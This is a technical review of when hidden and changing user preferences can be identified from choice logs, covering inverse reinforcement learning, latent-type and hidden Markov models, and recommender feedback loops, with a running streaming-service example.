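Both conditions of Theorem 4 concern the environment. Full access means that every situation has some chance of occurring at the last decision. It fails, for example, if the service shows crime screens on odd evenings and comedy screens on even ones regardless of what Mara does. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to every reward on odd evenings and subtracting 1 from every reward on even ones would then cancel out when looking ahead from an odd evening. Full action rank means that different sequences of picks lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each situation, with later time discounted. The number of linearly independent schedules must equal the number of situations. Under the rule that promotes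 Mara's last pick, both conditions hold within two evenings because she can steer towards either screen.

If the service ignored her picks, every sequence of picks would bring the same schedule of screens, and the analyst could never learn how much she prefers one screen to the other. That matters fairly little here, because the future terms for crime and comedy would be equal and cancel, so her log-odds would give the taste gap directly, in units of λ.

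Relying on the last evening is also difficult in practice because Mara has only one. Cao and colleagues point out that a finite horizon requires many complete runs instead of a single long one. In practice those runs would come from many people, who would all need the same reward and the same known end date.

### Two environments and one reward

We can also determine v by observing people who have the same reward in two different environments. Cao and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that this determines the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough in their transitions or discount factors. They differ enough if any set of values that fits the first environment but is wrong by more than a constant has no counterpart that fits the second.

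Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check. They stack the transition matrices of both environments into one large matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of situations. In tests on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 situations, the rank was always the required 35.

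They also found that no number of environments is enough to recover the reward when part of the situation changes regardless of what the person does, as the weather or the stock market does. For example, Mara might get a bonus from every winter evening, whatever she played. Since her picks can't bring winter closer, the bonus could never be inferred from them.

Rolland and colleagues suggest that one person in an environment that changes over time could stand in for two people in different environments, provided the reward stays fixed.

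That requirement matters here because the reward may change. Suppose that on 1 July the service stops promoting Mara's last pick and instead chooses each evening's screen by coin toss. Her crime share falls from 80% to 50% on both screens. Her picks no longer affect tomorrow's screen, so the even split means that she now has no taste for crime. If her reward did not change, she never had a taste for crime, and the analyst can recover everything, including the 1.54 that the crime screen is worth. If her reward could change, she may have lost a taste gap of 1.386 around 1 July. She may instead have lost a gap of 0.5 and valued the crime screen at 0.98 more than the other, and other combinations also fit. Comparing a user before and after a change of policy identifies her reward only if it did not change in between, so the comparison cannot show whether it changed.

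The comparison can sometimes show that the reward changed. Under a fixed reward, switching to the coin removes the same future term from the log-odds on both screens, so both must fall by the same amount. If they fell by 1.4 on the crime screen and 0.3 on the comedy screen, no fixed reward would fit, and either her taste changed or some other part of the model is wrong. The test cannot detect a taste for crime that weakened equally on both screens.

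Amin and Singh go further and let the experimenter design the environments. Their procedure first finds the best and worst situations by offering the person choices between pairs. It then offers each remaining situation against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. Each experiment tests all the situations at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. For 1,000 titles and a precision of 1% of the reward range, the procedure needs about 27 experiments.

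In the simulations, an agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid whose squares were worth between 0 and 10. With a single maze, even the best of 1,300 variants of a standard method misjudged at least one square's value by more than 5. Choosing new mazes in response to the results reduced the error. The simulated agents always took the best available action, and their rewards never changed. A real subscriber's tastes would have to stay the same through 27 rounds of unusual recommendations. If recommendations change preferences, the experiments would alter the preferences they were meant to measure.

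### What an analyst can still answer

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some ambiguity about the reward is unavoidable because people can have different reasons for the same action. They therefore work out exactly which rewards remain possible under each standard model of behaviour. How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Any reward that reproduces the behaviour is enough for a system that only has to imitate someone, but a system that is supposed to learn what the person wants needs the right one.

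Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, make the similar point that a prediction that answers a "what if" question can be identifiable even when the model is not. They give examples of identifiable and unidentifiable predictions in firms' decisions to enter or leave a market and in farmers' use of land.

Mara's two screens give an example of each. Before 1 July, the analyst has only her 80% crime share under the rule that promotes her last pick. Suppose the service keeps that rule and offers a perk worth 0.5 to her for every crime drama she plays. Her log-odds rise to 1.886 whether she has a taste gap of 1.386 or has no taste for crime and values the crime screen at 1.54 more. Every reward that fits her log gives a crime share of 87%, so the analyst can predict the share without knowing which reward is true.

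Suppose the service switched to the coin toss. Her share would stay at 80% if she has a taste gap of 1.386 and fall to 50% if she has none. Her log does not show which would happen. This type of question matters for induced change, which is always measured by comparison with a different policy.

An analyst can get a range by making a modest assumption. If the crime screen is worth between 0 and 1 more to her than the comedy screen, her share under the coin toss must lie between 62% and 80%. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, gives a general method for computing such bounds and shows that the possible values of a single numerical outcome always form an interval.

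Data from more than one environment can also make it possible to predict behaviour when the reward can't be fully recovered. Rolland and colleagues simulated an agent on a windy grid, where full recovery is impossible because the wind changes by itself. After observing agents under four wind patterns, they could predict the best behaviour under any other, because all the remaining candidate rewards imply the same behaviour there. The method only works if the reward stays the same in the new environment, so it can't predict the behaviour of someone whose tastes the new policy would change.

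### Limiting how the reward may move

Some researchers let the reward change but restrict how. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a time-varying reward can be ambiguous at every step, and proposes two restrictions. One is to look for the reward that switches the fewest times, and the other is to build the rewards at all times from the same small set of features.

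These restrictions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. In the 30-evening example, Mara chooses crime with probability 80% on every evening until the last, and 50% on the last. One analyst looks for the reward with the fewest switches. A constant reward fits, so this analyst concludes that Mara had no taste for crime and that nothing changed. Another analyst describes each title by genre alone and lets the weight on genre vary freely from evening to evening. In that model one screen can't be worth more than the other, so the future term drops out and the log-odds give the weight each evening. This analyst concludes that Mara had a taste gap of 1.386 and lost it on the last evening. Both answers are unique, but each depends on the analyst's restriction as well as the data.

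Work on animal behaviour mostly uses features with weights that change over time. *Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning for characterizing animal behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) describes an animal's reward as a weighted mixture of a few "goal maps", each assigning a reward to every location. One map might represent water and another shelter. The maps stay fixed while their weights change smoothly. Using a few fixed maps greatly reduces the number of unknowns, and smoothness means that observations at one moment help estimate the weights at neighbouring moments. However, assuming smoothness also makes a sudden change of goal look gradual.

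*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) instead models the animal as switching between a small number of fixed rewards. This gives each change a date, which would help someone investigating whether a user's tastes shifted when the service changed its policy. However, the model would also assign dates to a gradual drift that had no distinct moments of change.

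*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) models reward using fixed features whose weights change over time. It computes the weights by subtracting the value of the future from the animal's apparent preferences. The formula uses the current weights to value future situations, which assumes that the animal expects its current goals to last. A person who foresaw a change in her own tastes would violate that assumption.

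*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük et al., 2021) studies people whose behaviour changes because they are learning. In a contextual bandit, a choice does not affect which situation comes next, so the troublesome value term disappears. This assumption fits a doctor whose next patient does not depend on the last prescription better than it fits Mara, whose picks determine what her screen shows next.

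Their simulations also show how much the error grows when the estimation assumes no link between the rewards at different times. When they split the data into five periods and estimated a separate reward for each, the error was about 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the type of learner. With a separate estimate for every time step, it was 0.35 to 0.44, not far below the 0.55 of an uninformative baseline. More data per step would reduce this error but would not identify v.

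Researchers often judge these methods by how well they predict behaviour. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* describes the smooth model of Ashwood and colleagues as the standard on that measure, and uses the same measure to compare its own switching model with it. Researchers can learn from such a comparison that a restriction fits badly, but not which of the two accounts of Mara's last evening is right, because both predict exactly the same picks.

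## When can a hidden preference state be recovered from sequences of choices?

The two analysts of Mara's last evening disagreed because they restricted her reward in different ways. Another common restriction is to assume that preferences take only a few forms. If every subscriber belongs to one of a few types, or moves between a few states by a fixed rule, a handful of picks per person can be enough to work out what each type or state is like and how common it is.

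### A type that lasts for the whole history

Reinforcement learning researchers model fixed types with a latent Markov decision process (latent MDP). *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of M ordinary decision processes that share situations and actions but differ in their transition probabilities and rewards. Each episode uses one of the M processes throughout, chosen at random at the start, and the learner never observes which one.

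In a latent MDP applied to this setting, the learner is the service, an episode is one subscriber's history, the actions are exposures, and the hidden draw is the subscriber's type, a fixed preference. Because the type can't change during the episode, results about latent MDPs concern how a preference is revealed. The fixed-taste story about genres A and B is an example. Half of the users (the A-lovers) pick A with probability 0.9, and the other half pick it with probability 0.1.

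Modeling a preference that changes during the history requires a hidden state with transition probabilities. The simplest such model is the hidden Markov model, in which the state changes independently of exposures. If exposures can also change the state, the model is a partially observed Markov decision process.

In the fixed-taste story, we assumed that the service already knew the two types when it made its forecasts. Learning the types from the log is harder.

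### Why two types need three picks

A log of T days determines only the first T moments of p, a user's probability of picking A. In the fixed-taste population, the first three are 0.5, 0.41 and 0.365, which are the shares of users with the histories A, AA and AAA.

Two days therefore give two moments, but there are three unknowns: each type's probability of picking A and the share of subscribers who belong to the first type. Other populations can therefore produce the same two moments. For example, 60% of subscribers could pick A with a probability of about 0.827 and 40% with a probability of about 0.010. Any share between 39% and 61% works with suitable probabilities. At the lower end, 39% of subscribers always pick A and the rest pick it 18% of the time.

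The third moment separates them, because the 60/40 population has an AAA share of about 0.339 instead of 0.365. We can also solve for the types directly. The two types' probabilities are the solutions of p² = sp − d for some numbers s and d. Averaging this equation over subscribers gives 0.41 = 0.5s − d. Multiplying it by p and then averaging gives 0.365 = 0.41s − 0.5d. So s = 1 and d = 0.09, and the solutions are 0.9 and 0.1. Since the overall average is 0.5, the types are equally common.

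Only the names of the types remain undetermined, since the log is the same whether the A-lovers are called type 1 or type 2. Statisticians call this label swapping. In *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) count a model as identifiable if this is its only ambiguity.

### More types and more varied slates

With r types and the same slate every day, there are 2r − 1 unknowns, and each extra day adds one moment. An analyst therefore needs at least 7 days for four types and 199 days for a hundred types.

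Varying the slates reduces this number a lot. Allman and colleagues prove that when each day's choice probabilities can differ, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 two-option picks are enough, where r is the number of types and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is 5 picks for four types and 15 for a hundred. Varying the slates helps because each of the 32,768 possible histories of 15 picks then has its own probability, whereas only the number of As is informative when the slate never changes.

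The proof relies on a theorem by Kruskal. The analyst sorts the days into three groups and makes a table for each group, with one row per type listing the probability of every pattern of picks. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number k such that, in every set of k rows, no row is a weighted sum of the others. If the three ranks add up to at least 2r + 2, where r is the number of types, the log determines the types up to their names. In the example, each day is its own group, with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each rank is 2, so the total is 6, the minimum the theorem requires. If both types responded identically to the third slate, its rank would fall to 1, leaving only two informative days, which we have seen are too few.

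The formula for varied slates holds generically, meaning that the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible probabilities. Allman and colleagues argue that this is generally good enough for data analysis, because randomly drawn probabilities would miss the exceptions. A service's design can still produce one, for example by showing the same slate every day. Having more independent numbers in the data than unknowns doesn't guarantee recovery either. With three types and four two-option picks, the data give 15 independent numbers for 14 unknowns, yet infinitely many settings fit, and adding a fifth pick is enough to fix this.

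Economists have a similar result. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) shows that three periods suffice in a simple case if the observed conditions, such as prices or slates, take at least as many values as there are types and shift the types' choices in sufficiently different ways. If the last choice also affects the next one, the result requires at least six periods and a choice rule that stays the same over time.

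Bruneel-Zupanc (2025), in *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models*, extends their argument to people who make two choices at once, such as what to watch and for how long. In this model, each person has a permanent type and taste shocks that last one period. The extended argument requires more than six observations per person.

### What recovery costs

Even when the types are identifiable, recovering them can take an enormous amount of data. If the two types picked A with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, the argument from three moments would still work, but the AAA share would differ by only 0.00005 between the equal population and its 60/40 rival, compared with 0.026 before. The analyst would need about 170 million users, instead of about 1,400, for that difference to reach two standard errors.

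Kwon and colleagues prove that in some latent MDPs with S situations, A actions and M types, finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of (SA/M)^M/ε² episodes, however the learner explores. For 10 situations and 10 actions, leaving out ε and a constant factor, that is 2,500 episodes for two types, 3.2 million for five and 10 billion for ten. The hard case works like a combination lock. One type gives a reward after M actions in exactly the right order, and any other order earns nothing and provides no information about how close it was.

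A subscriber's type is probably easier to infer than a lock's combination, and Kwon and colleagues give conditions under which learning doesn't take exponentially many episodes. One condition, separation, requires that for every situation and exposure, the absolute differences between any two types' response probabilities sum to at least δ. The types at 0.9 and 0.1 differ by 1.6, and those at 0.55 and 0.45 by 0.2. With enough separation, a fairly short history reveals a subscriber's type, and the service learns about as fast as if someone told it the type at the end of each episode. However, the history length in their theorem grows with 1/δ⁴, and the algorithm has to start from a roughly correct model.

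They use a sufficient set of tests to find that starting model. A test pairs a planned sequence of exposures with a particular sequence of responses, and each type has some probability of producing those responses. A set of tests is sufficient if no type's list of probabilities across the tests is a weighted sum of the other types' lists. Suppose there are three types, who pick A with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Tests of one pick are not sufficient, because the middle type has the same probabilities as an equal mixture of the other two. Tests of two picks are sufficient, because the middle type produces AA 25% of the time and the mixture produces it 41% of the time.

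The histories before the test must meet a similar condition, and some known policy must have a reasonable chance of reaching every situation with every type. In simulations with three processes, seven situations and two actions, the method used a million short episodes to learn the starting model. It failed when the separation was below 0.2.

Label swapping also becomes a practical problem at this stage. The service might find two types among people looking at a crime screen and two among people looking at a comedy screen, without knowing which crime-screen type corresponds to which comedy-screen type. Kwon and colleagues match the types by assuming that the situations are sufficiently connected.

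### Good recommendations without recovery

*Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) drops the separation condition for a narrower class of problems, reward-mixing processes, in which all types share transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards. This suits a service that uses the same rule for every user to determine which screen comes next.

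Their method again uses moments, but a moment is now the probability that a randomly drawn subscriber gives a particular list of responses to a particular list of exposures. Matching the moments for lists of up to 2M − 1 exposures, or up to the length of the episode if that is shorter, is enough to find a near-optimal policy. With two types, that means lists of up to three exposures. If the analyst knows in advance that the two types are equally common, lists of up to two are enough, because that knowledge rules out the 60/40 population.

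By a related theorem in the paper, every history has the same probability in two populations, with M₁ and M₂ types, if their moments match up to degree M₁ + M₂ − 1. For two types and three types, that degree is four, so the history probabilities of the 0.9-and-0.1 population and the earlier three-type population had to differ by the fourth day. Three days are therefore enough to recover two types only if the analyst knows that there are two.

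The number of episodes needed still grows quickly with the number of types, M. The upper bound is roughly (SA)^(2M−1)/ε², and some cases need at least SA raised to a power proportional to √M.

The service can find a good policy even when the log does not determine the types. Suppose it shows each film to a subscriber at most once, and the two types differ on only one film, which half of the subscribers would play with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. In the log, 50% of subscribers play the film, the same share as if everyone played it with probability 0.5. The service's picks are no worse for its being unable to distinguish these cases, because no other pick depends on the difference.

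Even when recovery is possible, it can take more data than learning to make good recommendations. For two types, Kwon and colleagues note that recovering the model to accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes, compared with 1/ε² for a near-optimal policy. Halving the error therefore takes sixteen times as many episodes for the model and four times as many for the policy.

Predictive state representations do not use hidden states. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2022) describes a system by its predictions for a small set of core tests, from which every other prediction follows as a weighted sum. If one type of user picks A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the probability that the next two picks are both A is always the probability that the next pick is A, minus 0.09. After one A, for example, the probability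 of two more is 0.73 and the probability of one more is 0.82. A service that had learned this rule could forecast picks well without representing either type, so accurate forecasts do not show that it has recovered anyone's preferences.

### Preferences that move by themselves

In a hidden Markov model, Mara has a current favourite genre, which may switch overnight, and her pick may or may not match it. The analyst must distinguish switches in taste from erratic picks. The table shows three populations that look the same when the analyst compares consecutive days.

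| | Fixed favourite | Some of both | Exact picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick matches the favourite | 90% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Favourite switches overnight | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Picks agree one day apart | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Picks agree two days apart | 0.820 | 0.756 | 0.705 |

Erratic picks lower the agreement by the same amount however far apart the days are, but switches accumulate. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 turns it into a correlation. In the middle column, the correlation is 0.64 after one day and 0.512 after two. It therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per night, which corresponds to a 10% chance of switching each night. Switching alone would give a one-day correlation of 0.8, so the further drop to 0.64 must come from erratic picks.

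This shortcut relies on the symmetry between the genres, but Allman and colleagues prove a general version. For r hidden states and two options, 2r − 1 consecutive picks generically determine both the switching probabilities and the pick probabilities in each state, up to the names of the states. With more options, fewer picks are needed. Ten hidden states need 19 picks with two options, 5 with four and 3 with ten.

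One exception is when Mara chooses her favourite each night by tossing a coin. Her picks are then a sequence of independent coin tosses, whether they match her favourite always or only half the time. Petrie's original proof for hidden Markov models excludes such cases by requiring the matrix of switching probabilities to be invertible.

The model also assumes that exposures don't affect the switches. If an analyst fitted it to data from the promotion story, where the service causes the changes, they would get the right-hand column and conclude that tastes drift by themselves.

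Even when the switching probabilities are known exactly, an individual's favourite remains somewhat uncertain. Suppose Mara belongs to the middle population and picks B after a long run of As. There is a 68% chance that her favourite has switched and a 32% chance that she still prefers A and made an unusual pick. If her next pick is A, the probability that her favourite was B at the time of the earlier pick falls to 26%, and if it is B, the probability rises to 93%. Only a few picks are informative about a favourite that keeps changing, whereas every pick adds information about a fixed type.

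### Preferences that respond to exposures

To study induced change, we need a model in which exposures and picks can move the hidden state. Hu and Shum (2012) allow for this in *Nonparametric identification of dynamic models with unobserved state variables*. Each period has a hidden state and an observed record, which for Mara would be the exposure and her pick. They show that five periods of records identify the joint law by which the record and the state evolve, or four if that law stays the same over time.

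The 2008 draft by Hu and Shum assumes that the next record and state depend only on the current record and state. It also assumes that the current state affects the next record only through the current record and the next state.

The analyst starts with records from four consecutive days, holds the two middle records fixed, and tabulates how the first record predicts the last. The table is the product of three factors: how the first record predicts the hidden state on the third day, how likely the third record is in each state, and how each state predicts the fourth record. Changing the middle records in turn gives four such tables. Combining them cancels the first factor and leaves a matrix whose eigenvectors are the predictions for the fourth record in each hidden state. The analyst then uses a fifth day to link one day's state to the next.

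This works only if the hidden states give sufficiently different predictions, so that the tables are invertible. The preference states in the first section of this report fail that condition because they are lists of continuous numbers, while picks and slates are discrete. Hu and Shum warn that such models may not be identifiable without further assumptions. The analyst could assume a small number of states or add a continuous measurement, such as minutes watched.

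Each hidden state must also have a different eigenvalue, which measures how strongly yesterday's record changes the odds of today's record for someone in that state. Recommender data can violate this condition. Suppose the service promotes the last pick 90% of the time and the other genre 10% of the time, and Mara's pick depends only on the promotion and her current preference. When we compare days with different promotions but the same pick, her choice probabilities cancel out of the eigenvalue. It equals (0.9 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.1) = 81 for every preference state, because the service chooses promotions without access to her preference. If the service always promoted the last pick, computing the eigenvalue would require dividing by zero.

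The condition could hold if yesterday's pick also directly affected today's, and the effect differed between preference states, for example if cliffhangers worked better on crime fans. If the condition fails, recovery may still be possible by another argument, because the theorem gives only sufficient conditions. For instance, the hidden Markov argument can be used if today's pick affects neither tomorrow's preference nor tomorrow's exposure.

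In a model of a depot manager who decides when to replace bus engines, Hu and Shum found that the invertibility condition failed when the hidden state affected only his decisions, not the recorded mileage.

In *Ada-Diffuser*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to systems that learn to plan from recorded behaviour. They prove that four consecutive observations, including one after the moment of interest, identify the probability distribution of a changing hidden factor at that moment. They call their assumptions mild and test them on simulated robots in changing wind. Wind pushes a robot directly, so it affects the recorded motion even before the robot reacts. A preference that affects only picks has no direct effect on exposures. The theorem also requires distinct values of the ratio discussed above, which equalled 81 for every subscriber, so it does not cover that example.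 The hidden factor in their set-up also evolves by itself, so it represents independent change.

### What the recovered state means

These theorems recover the hidden state only up to some transformation. For comparison, *Identifiable Latent Bandits* (Balcıoğlu, Mwai and colleagues, 2024) considers patients whose hidden condition stays constant while doctors take noisy measurements and try treatments. The paper assumes that different conditions always give different measurements, and it recovers each patient's condition up to an invertible affine transformation, which can shift, rescale and mix the numbers that describe it.

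| Result | Hidden state | Observations per person | Recovered up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allman and colleagues, types | One of r, fixed | 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 two-option picks | The names of the types |
| Allman and colleagues, hidden Markov | One of r, moving | 2r − 1 two-option picks | The names of the states |
| Balcıoğlu and colleagues | List of numbers, fixed | Repeated measurements | An invertible affine transformation |
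| Hu and Shum | One number, moving | 5 records, or 4 if stationary | A monotone transformation, until the analyst fixes a scale |
| Feng and colleagues | Factor that moves by itself | 4 consecutive observations | Any invertible transformation |

These ambiguities are often harmless for choosing treatments or exposures. Balcıoğlu and colleagues show that the ambiguity in their model does not affect a treatment's expected reward when rewards are linear in the hidden condition. The ambiguities matter more for measuring preference change. In the first section, promotion raised Mara's gap between crime and comedy by 1.0. A monotone transformation can turn that 1.0 into any other positive number, so an analyst could learn from the log that her liking for crime rose but not by how much. If the transformation can be any invertible function, the analyst cannot learn even the direction of the change.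 The analyst can still recover the probability of each pick in each state and, if the recovered law also holds under another policy, the share of people in each state under that policy. Induced change could then be reported as a difference in those shares.

Fixing a scale by convention can be misleading. Hu and Shum suggest labelling each hidden state with a summary of what it predicts, such as the median of the next observation. In their bus example, this label depends on the current mileage as well as the original hidden state. A preference score built this way could change when a promotion changed, even if the preference stayed the same.

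A recovered state is also only a label for a pattern of behaviour until a choice rule links it to a preference. If Mara's brother starts using her account, a hidden Markov model may correctly recover two states and the nights on which they alternate, although neither person's taste has changed. In an example from Hu and Shum's slides on their result, the observed data are brand choices and advertisements seen, and the hidden state is what the consumer currently believes about each brand. The theorem does not distinguish such a belief from a taste.

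To get from recovered states to utilities, Hu and Shum also assume that people plan optimally over an infinite horizon in a stationary environment, that the analyst knows their discount factor and the distribution of the random shocks to their choices, and that one option has a utility of zero in every state. If comedy is the option set to zero, a growing liking for comedy will look like a growing dislike of everything else.

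Choice data cannot distinguish two preference states that lead to the same choices on everything a streaming service shows. Suppose 30% of subscribers like crime dramas and are indifferent to documentaries, 20% like both, and the service has never shown anyone a documentary. Allman and colleagues point out that when two classes are identical, the data determine only the sum of their shares, which is 50% here. If a subscriber moved from the first group to the second, her choices would not reveal the change until the service showed her a documentary.

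## What does the system's own policy do to the evidence?

A recommender uses past picks to choose today's slate. The slate limits today's pick, which becomes training data for the next policy, so a gap like the missing documentaries can persist. This makes it hard to tell which picks come from people's preferences and which from the recommendations, because the recommendations are also meant to follow those preferences. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this problem algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

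### Confounding, missing coverage and real effects

The loop causes three problems. First, exposure is confounded with taste, because what people see depends on the tastes they already had. Second, coverage is incomplete, because some people never get certain exposures. Third, exposure may itself change tastes. The analyst wants to measure this effect, but it invalidates any correction that treats tastes as fixed.

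The service with genres A and B, which promotes each user's last pick, has the first two problems. In both the drifting-taste and promotion stories, 82% of users pick A when A is on top and 18% pick A when B is on top, a difference of 64 percentage points. If tastes drift, promotion causes none of this difference, because the users who see A on top are those who preferred it yesterday, and most still do.

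The usual remedy for confounding is to compare similar users. Here, the analyst would take users who picked A yesterday and compare those who saw A on top today with those who saw B on top. This log doesn't allow that comparison because nobody who picked A yesterday saw B on top today.

Suppose instead that the service promotes the last pick 90% of the time and the other genre 10% of the time, at random.

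| | Drifting tastes | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of promotion on picks | 0 | 0.64 |
| Raw difference, last pick always promoted | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Raw difference, last pick promoted 90% of the time | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Same policy, comparing users with the same last pick | 0 | 0.64 |

With drifting tastes, the raw difference is still 0.51, and all of it is due to confounding. But among users who picked A yesterday, 82% pick it again whichever genre is on top, so comparing users with the same previous pick correctly gives a difference of zero. The analyst doesn't need to observe anyone's taste, because the service's promotions depend on taste only through yesterday's pick, which is in the log. The comparison would fail if an editor chose some promotions using information that isn't in the log.

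### Models of the loop

Chaney and colleagues simulated the feedback loop with fixed preferences. Their 100 users each chose one item per round, never the same one twice, and knew in advance roughly 98% of each item's value to them. Users favoured items near the top of the list, so the tenth item had to look about 6.3 times as valuable as the first to compete with it.

In a simulation where users' preferences cannot change, training a recommender only once led similar users to consume slightly more similar items for a while, and then the effect faded. When the recommender retrained every round, every method except random recommendation made users' behaviour more alike than perfect recommendations would have, without a matching gain in value to users. Narrower viewing in a log is therefore not by itself evidence of narrower tastes. The paper also warns that testing recommenders on such a log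 favours those that resemble the one that produced it.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model a user whose interest in an item changes as the service shows it to her. In their simulations, clicking on the item typically raises her interest by a small step, and seeing it without clicking lowers her interest by the same step. A user with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises by an average of 0.46 of a step each time she sees the item. At an interest of −1, it falls by the same amount on average. They prove that under conditions like these, interest grows without limit in either the positive or negative direction if the service keeps showing the item.

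Even random recommendations have this effect, though slowly, so part of the growth doesn't count as induced change if random recommendation is the baseline policy. Jiang and colleagues model a single user whose interest in one item doesn't affect her interest in any other, and they assume that her interest changes in steps that never shrink. They acknowledge that how people's interests actually change is usually unknown.

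Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues criticise this model in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021) for treating items as unrelated and for not specifying how the service chooses them. In their own model, the service learns a set of preference weights for the user, and the user's true chance of liking an item equals the service's prediction plus a drift term, which is positive for items the service scores above zero and negative for those below. For example, if the service predicts 62%, a user with a sensitivity of 0.1 likes the item 66% of the time. The service then raises its prediction, and her true chance rises again. They prove that if the items are varied enough, the service's estimate on average becomes more extreme at every step and never settles.

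This model relies on the strong assumption that a user's preferences are always close to the service's estimate. If the service mistakenly started out treating Mara as a comedy fan, in the model she would become one. Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a live test at Facebook, in which showing people fewer potentially objectionable videos raised engagement by up to 2%. The test measured behaviour under a different policy, and engagement could have risen without any change in preferences.

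Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of the film-rating site MovieLens, in which Nguyen and others found that users engaged with a narrower range of films over time. Models in which users' preferences stay fixed and models in which they change can both produce that pattern.

### Weighting picks by the chance of exposure

Inverse propensity weighting is a standard correction for confounding. It weights each record by one divided by the propensity, which is the probability with which the service chose that exposure.

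In an example with 1,000 users whose tastes drift, half picked A yesterday and the rest picked B. The service promotes each user's last pick to the top 90% of the time. Of the 500 who picked A, 450 see it on top today and 369 of those pick it. Of the 500 who picked B, 50 see A on top and 9 of those pick it. The unweighted share picking A among users who saw it on top is 378 out of 500, or 76%. Weighting divides each count by the probability that those users saw A on top, which gives 369/0.9 = 410 and 9/0.1 = 90, or 500 out of 1,000 (50%). The weighted share picking A is also 50% among users who saw B on top, so the estimated effect of promotion is zero, which matches the true effect in this example.

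The method requires the analyst to know the propensities, which is easy if the service records them and difficult otherwise. Every exposure under comparison must also have a non-zero propensity for every kind of user. In a preliminary test with their simulated users, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could both make behaviour less uniform and raise its value to users. They advise services to log, at a minimum, what users did and information about the recommender running at the time.

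Weighting also makes estimates noisier. In the example, nine picks count as 90, and the 500 users who saw A on top give an estimate only about as precise as 180 equally weighted users would. If the service departed from the last pick 1% of the time, the equivalent number would be about 20.

The noise is much worse for estimates of induced change, which require comparing whole sequences of exposures. To estimate from this log what would have happened under a coin-toss baseline, the analyst has to multiply the weights for successive days. Over ten days, a log of a million users gives an estimate about as precise as one from 37 users whose exposures were actually set by coin toss. Assuming a model of how exposures affect people can reduce the noise, but then the answer depends on that model.

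### Adjusting across repeated retraining

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) adapts weighting to a service that retrains at every step. In the paper's causal diagram, past ratings affect the next recommendations only through the service's current estimate of users' preferences. Adjusting for that estimate, which the service already has, therefore removes the confounding.

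The basic version requires the service to be able to recommend any set of films to any set of users at every step. A service that never recommends the same film twice violates this. Krauth and colleagues fill such gaps with data from other times. If the service recommended a film to Mara in March and cannot do so again in June, they use her March rating in place of the missing June one.

This version rests on three assumptions:

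- Recommending a title to one user does not affect the ratings of other users or other titles at that step.
- A user's response to a recommended title has the same distribution at all times.
- Every user has some chance of receiving every title at some point.

The first assumption is doubtful for picks from a slate, where titles compete with each other. The second rules out the change this report is about, since a March rating can replace a June rating only if Mara's taste stayed the same. The paper's diagram also has no arrow from recommendations to true preferences.

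Krauth and colleagues say the method can handle changing preferences if the model of ratings includes time. Their example lets a user's preferences depend on the date but not on what she has seen. Such a model can represent independent change but would have to treat induced change as a trend over time.

### Removing the recommender from a table of ratings

In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) attempt the harder task of recovering what users' ratings would have been without the recommender. They start from a single table of ratings, without dates, exposures or propensities, and acknowledge that the task is impossible without strong assumptions.

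In this model, the service recommends items similar to those a user has rated highly, and users accept its suggestions with a constant probability α. Feedback is assumed to leave each user's average rating and each item's overall size in the table roughly unchanged, and its effects weaken with each round. The true ratings never change.

A singular value decomposition then splits the adjusted table into shared patterns of taste, each with a strength σ. Under these assumptions, feedback strengthens each pattern according to

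σ_observed = σ_true / (1 − α σ_true²)

and solving this for σ_true undoes the feedback. With α = 1, an observed strength of 1 becomes 0.62, while an observed strength of 0.1 becomes 0.099, so the correction mostly affects the strongest patterns.

Sinha and colleagues use the corrected table to estimate the share of ratings that the recommender influenced. Their estimate is about 0.04 to 0.05 for Jester, a set of joke ratings collected without a recommender. It is 0.27 for Netflix and 0.28 to 0.38 for three MovieLens datasets. MusicLab, a music download experiment, provides a more informative comparison because both of its datasets cover 48 songs and about 7,000 users. The estimate was 0.11 when users could not see download counts and 0.15 when they could.

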